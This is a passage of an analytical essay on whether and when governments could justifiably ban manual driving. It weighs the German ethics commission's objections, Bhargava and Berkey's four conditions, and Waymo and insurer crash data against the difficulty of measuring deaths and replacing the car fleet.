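A German government ethics commission has expressed doubts about making people use autonomous cars. The transport minister appointed it in 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its fourteen members included Christoph Lütge, who had co-supervised Müller's thesis. Its 2017 report, *Automated and Connected Driving*, sets out 20 rules. Under the sixth, society may have a duty to introduce automated systems that prevent harm, but a law that forces people to use them is "ethically questionable if it entails submission to technological imperatives". The Commission feared that people would become mere parts of a network.

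In its discussion of the rules, the Commission argues that freedom includes the freedom not to use a technology. It writes that compulsory automation would severely restrict people's opportunities for development, including their enjoyment of driving, and that a general gain in safety could not justify this by itself. The phrase "by itself" leaves room for other reasons, such as fairness to people who bear the danger of traffic but never drive.

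Lütge explained the position in the Technical University of Munich interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. Engineers had told the Commission that driving becomes less safe when humans intervene. Lütge did not dispute this, but said that people have "a basic right not to be obliged to submit to technology" and must be able to switch automated control off. His argument, unlike Ratoff's, does not depend on the added risk being small. His position conflicts with Müller and Gogoll's, although all three work in the tradition of order ethics.

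The Commission's argument is most convincing when the risk falls on the person who refuses the technology. The Commission compares a car that will not start for a driver who has skipped a required break with a care robot that forces a patient to take medicine, and says that people must keep the right to drive while tired. But a patient who refuses medicine usually endangers only themselves, whereas a tired driver can kill a pedestrian who did not agree to the risk.

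The Ethics Commission also treats compulsion differently when it discusses crashes, mentioning compulsory vaccination with approval because it lowers everyone's risk before anybody knows whom it will harm. A supporter of a ban could say the same of compulsory automation. The law could also require autonomous cars without putting them all under central control, which partly answers the fear of becoming part of a network.

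Di Fabio later put the Commission's view in constitutional terms. In a Volkswagen interview quoted in CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving*, he says that the state must promote technologies that significantly reduce accidents, but must not leave citizens with no choice except to rely on automated systems. This is a former judge's opinion, not a ruling. Jennifer Sensiba, who wrote the article, suggests that his view may rest on the constitutional rights to life and to free movement, but Di Fabio does not say so. Free movement would be a weak basis, for the same reason that Kranak's derivation probably fails, and the people whom drivers endanger also have a right to life.

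Di Fabio also thinks that insurers could end manual driving without a ban, by making it too expensive. Society would then have to decide whether to accept this or defend driving as a basic right. Ratoff's argument doesn't apply here, because it limits only what the state may forbid. The Commission's sixth rule is broader and treats as questionable even circumstances that make automation practically inescapable.

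The German legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), however, expected such objections to fail. In *Autonomous Driving*, she considered it very likely that the law would eventually forbid human driving, though she counted this among the technology's possible drawbacks.

Santoni de Sio and Fossa distinguish two kinds of autonomy: control over driving decisions, and the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility. Control is a reason to keep people at the wheel, while freedom through mobility is a reason to develop fully autonomous cars, especially for people who cannot drive. They could use such cars even if others kept driving, so their freedom supports a ban only if manual driving makes travel too dangerous or difficult for them.

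Santoni de Sio and Fossa add a third kind of autonomy, the ability to influence transport policy. The Commission likewise wants a democratic process, bound by fundamental rights, to weigh safety against freedom. A parliament could vote for a ban after such a process, unless a constitutional right like the one proposed in Texas prevented it.

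## When a ban would be justified

Whether a parliament should ban manual driving also depends on how safe the cars are, since Müller and Gogoll's argument requires autonomous cars to be significantly safer than manually driven ones. Other supporters of a ban have said more about the conditions that would have to be met first.

### Lives saved and drunk robots

In his 2016 Justia Verdict column *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?*, Michael Dorf imagines a time when driverless cars already dominate the roads. He asks whether people should still be free to drive if driverless cars are ten, a hundred or a thousand times less likely to have a serious crash, but doesn't settle on a figure. His main argument for a ban is that it would save many lives. Some of this benefit would come from autonomous cars coordinating their manoeuvres to avoid a collision, whereas an autonomous car facing a human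 driver can control only its own movements.

Dorf admits that a ban would have drawbacks, since some people drive for fun or out of nostalgia and others would be frightened in a car that drives itself. He compares the second group to people who are afraid of flying, whom society allows to travel by road although flying is safer. He also notes that American law requires cars to be "safe enough" and doesn't make everyone buy a Volvo. But the standard for "safe enough" changes with technology. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, yet nobody now thinks drivers should be free to do without them.

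Dorf overstates how many lives a ban would save when he weighs these drawbacks against tens of thousands of deaths a year. If driverless cars already dominate the roads, they have prevented most of those deaths, and a ban would save only the people whom the remaining human drivers would have killed.

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard wrote in 2017 that once autonomous cars are safer, a human driver will be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey observe that Sparrow and Howard offer little further argument for this claim, and try to supply one.

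### Bhargava and Berkey's four conditions

Their argument starts from a principle about choosing between two means to the same end. If one means puts other people at significantly higher risk of death or injury, and the safer one is equally available, comparably effective and comparably costly, a person must use the safer one. The principle makes manual driving wrong once four conditions hold:

1. Autonomous cars are as readily available to consumers as manual cars.
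2. They cost about the same.
3. They serve the purposes of car travel about as effectively and reliably.
4. They impose less risk of death and injury on others.

Bhargava and Berkey think drunk driving supports an even stricter principle, under which people must choose the safer means even if it is modestly more burdensome. Avoiding drunk driving can be inconvenient, but nobody accepts that as an excuse for driving drunk. Bhargava and Berkey also count the lost pleasure of driving as a modest burden.

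Müller and Gogoll give no exact definition of a significant risk or a modest cost. They suggest that even a 5% or 10% greater risk is significant when it falls on large populations. Whether a cost is modest depends on the person and the trip, so an extra five dollars might be modest for a long road trip but not for a drive to the supermarket.

Even today, the principle would require someone who could take either a Hummer or a smaller car through an area full of pedestrians, with hardly any other vehicles around, to take the smaller one. It does not require people to take the bus, because timetables, crowding and longer journeys can make public transport a worse and more burdensome way to travel. Nor does it generally forbid large SUVs, which carry more and protect their occupants better.

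### Why sales would end before driving does

Even if all four conditions held, Bhargava and Berkey would not ban manual driving at once. They accept a transition period in which autonomous and manually driven cars share the roads, because most people could not afford to replace their cars immediately and many need a car to get to work, especially where public transport is poor.

During the transition, Bhargava and Berkey would end the production and sale of new manual cars for public roads. People could still buy used ones for a time, and carmakers could still build manual cars for racetracks or museums. While autonomous cars remain more expensive, governments could offer tax credits to people who buy them, tax new manual cars much as they tax cigarettes, or buy manual cars back from their owners. Bhargava and Berkey would accept a slower transition, because scrapping working cars early could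 harm the environment and the money for buybacks might save more lives if spent on other safety measures.

Müller and Gogoll allow one exception, saying that an immediate ban would be appropriate if people could buy rides in autonomous cars for all their journeys at no more than the cost of driving, because nobody would then need to buy a new car. Cheap robotaxis could therefore bring a ban forward by many years.

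Bhargava and Berkey argue for compulsion by comparing autonomous cars to vaccines, which protect people best when almost everyone takes them. They cite estimates that autonomous cars would save 1,100 lives a year in the United States if they made up 10% of cars, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. On these figures, each of the first ten percentage points would save about 110 lives a year and each point between 50% and 90% about 300, so the people who switch last would make the greatest difference. Bhargava and Berkey also think compulsory autonomous cars are easier to justify than compulsory vaccines, because the cars do not intrude on anyone's body and expose people only to a lower level of a risk they already face.

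### What the crash data show

Most of the evidence on the fourth condition comes from one company. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis without a human driver in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The difference varies by type of crash:

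| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The figures for pedestrians and cyclists matter most for a ban, because these people bear the danger of cars without riding in them.

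Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. The human benchmark comes from police reports and leaves out freeways. Waymo raises the figure for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that nobody reports. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so careful drivers could object that it does not describe them.

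As a rough test of these choices, suppose one removes the allowance for unreported crashes and then another 30% of the human crashes, about the share of American road deaths that involve an alcohol-impaired driver. Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about 63% lower than the adjusted human average. A careful driver would have to be more than two and a half times as safe as that average to match Waymo.

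Independent researchers have found a large difference too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles. Its study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Its crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

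Insurance claims are another way to compare automated and human driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo. Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This answers the objection that new manual cars would make a ban unnecessary, at least for the equipment in cars now on the road.

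### Who causes the remaining crashes

*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was present and someone was injured or an airbag opened. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo's own behaviour plausibly contributed to only a handful, usually because it had stopped in a bad place.

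Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found the same pattern across all American operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. Human drivers strike and get struck equally often.

This supports a ban in a way that Bhargava and Berkey's estimates do not. In those estimates, much of the benefit comes from cars communicating with one another, but Waymo's cars already avoid most injury crashes while surrounded by human drivers. Better software in the Waymo could do little about many of the remaining crashes, but replacing the car behind it with a self-driving one might prevent them.

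### What the figures leave out

Jang also shows why injury figures can make driverless cars look safer than they are. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger, so fewer people were at risk. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, have fallen by a similar amount. Empty cars also cannot explain the drop in injuries to pedestrians.

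Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police data do not count untouched vehicles either. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Excluding such crashes treats both sides alike, but it leaves out much of the harm if driverless cars stop where they shouldn't more often than human drivers do.

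Regulators have also found dangerous behaviour that rarely shows up in crash counts. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that a June 2026 recall followed several incidents in which Waymos drove past closed ramps into construction sites. In November, according to Chen (2026) in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA began investigating whether an earlier recall had stopped Waymos from passing school buses that were letting children on or off. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. Waymo mentioned no collisions in its recall filing. Still, passing a stopped school bus is dangerous even when no child steps out, and a ban would be harder to defend if software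 updates did not reliably correct such faults.

Autonomous cars can also fail together. Understanding AI reports that in spring 2026 the Chinese company Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and that several crashes seem to have resulted. Human drivers do not all stop at once because of a single fault, so Bhargava and Berkey are too quick to say that autonomous cars only reduce risks people already face. Still, such failures would have to be very frequent or severe to cancel a reduction in risk as large as Waymo's.

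Good results in one place do not show that autonomous cars are safe everywhere. Waymo says that its cities have no appreciable snowfall and that it has driven only limited miles on freeways. It is also the only operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the others. Understanding AI notes that Tesla redacts the accounts of its crashes and that China releases no public crash data. A ban would make people depend on whichever autonomous cars they could get, and Waymo's record is weak evidence of how safe other companies' cars are.

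### Why deaths are hard to measure

Deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles may not show whether autonomous cars cause fewer of them. RAND, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 how far the cars would have to drive. Suppose they were exactly as deadly as human-driven traffic, which then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The chance that they would cover *n* miles without a death is

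(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ

A fleet with the same death rate per mile as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving about 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also reports this mileage. Driving that far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's death rate was lower than that of human drivers.

The required distance has changed since then. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates that 16,750 people died on American roads in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet needs to drive about 294 million miles without a death. Waymo was 23 million miles short at the end of June and had added about 100 million in the previous six months, so it probably passed that distance in August.

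People have died in crashes involving Waymos. In January 2025, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a car travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. In September 2025, Understanding AI reports, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it turned off the road to park, landed in the path of another car and died. Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the crash, but the death rate for human drivers also includes crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong.

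With two deaths, the distance needed rises to about 617 million miles. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that distance in spring 2028 if nobody else died. For the 271.3 million miles it had driven by June, the national rate predicts about 2.8 deaths. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer deaths nearly half the time, so Waymo's record on deaths is consistent with both a large improvement and no improvement.

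This comparison is only approximate because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways, and it counts each death once even when the crash involves several vehicles. For such reasons, Waymo advises against using national averages.

Other evidence makes a reduction in deaths likely. Waymo has been able to demonstrate a reduction in injuries because they are much more common than deaths. RAND's figures for 2013 show 77 reported injuries for every 100 million miles. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo also ran its software through reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations were the company's own and covered only one city.

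The Verge Today reports a broader complaint from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, that Waymo has driven only a tiny fraction of the miles Americans drive in a year. This is a better objection to treating Waymo's injury figures as evidence about every road in the country than to the figures themselves, against which it is a poor one. Their precision depends on how many miles and crashes Waymo has had, not on its share of all traffic.

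### Availability, cost and replacing the fleet

The other conditions are much further from being met. Bhargava and Berkey have in mind cars that need no human attention under any conditions, which IIHS says do not yet exist. Waymo's cars drive themselves only in certain areas and conditions. NetChoice, a technology trade group that favours them, reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 American cities, but in the first half of 2026 Waymo drove only about one mile for every 16,000 that Americans drove.

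The cost of the technology is falling. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* cites Waymo's statement that the hardware for its newest system costs less than $20,000 per vehicle. A taxi company can spread that sum over thousands of rides, but a family would pay it on top of the price of the car. Robotaxis may therefore meet the cost condition sooner than private cars, at least for city residents who travel little.

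Replacing the existing cars would take years more. Suppose that all new cars were autonomous from a certain date and that owners replaced a fifteenth of the existing cars each year. After five years, two thirds of the cars on the road would still be manual, and the last would be replaced after fifteen years.

Müller and Gogoll cite a forecast that self-driving cars would be "optional by 2024, mandatory by 2044". In 2024, they were an option only for passengers in a few places. Waymo had opened its service to the public in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles and began limited operations in Austin that year, but nobody could buy a car that drove itself everywhere. Making self-driving cars mandatory by 2044 without scrapping usable cars would require sales of new manual cars to end around 2029, at the illustrative replacement rate. That seems very unlikely while private buyers have nothing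 comparable to switch to.

No government appears to have proposed a general ban on manual driving. American regulators are still working out how to supervise autonomous cars. They require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. A legislature would have to require mileage reports before it could tell whether every company met the fourth condition.

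The conditions could hold in central Phoenix long before they held in a village with snowy roads and no robotaxis. A city might close its centre to manual cars while people in the surrounding region kept driving. That would fit the argument against unnecessary risk better than a ban that began nationwide on a single date, because people in the centre could give up driving without losing their transport. Commuters from outside would need somewhere to leave their cars and change to a robotaxi. If the change added much time or expense, the city could not claim that they had a comparable alternative.
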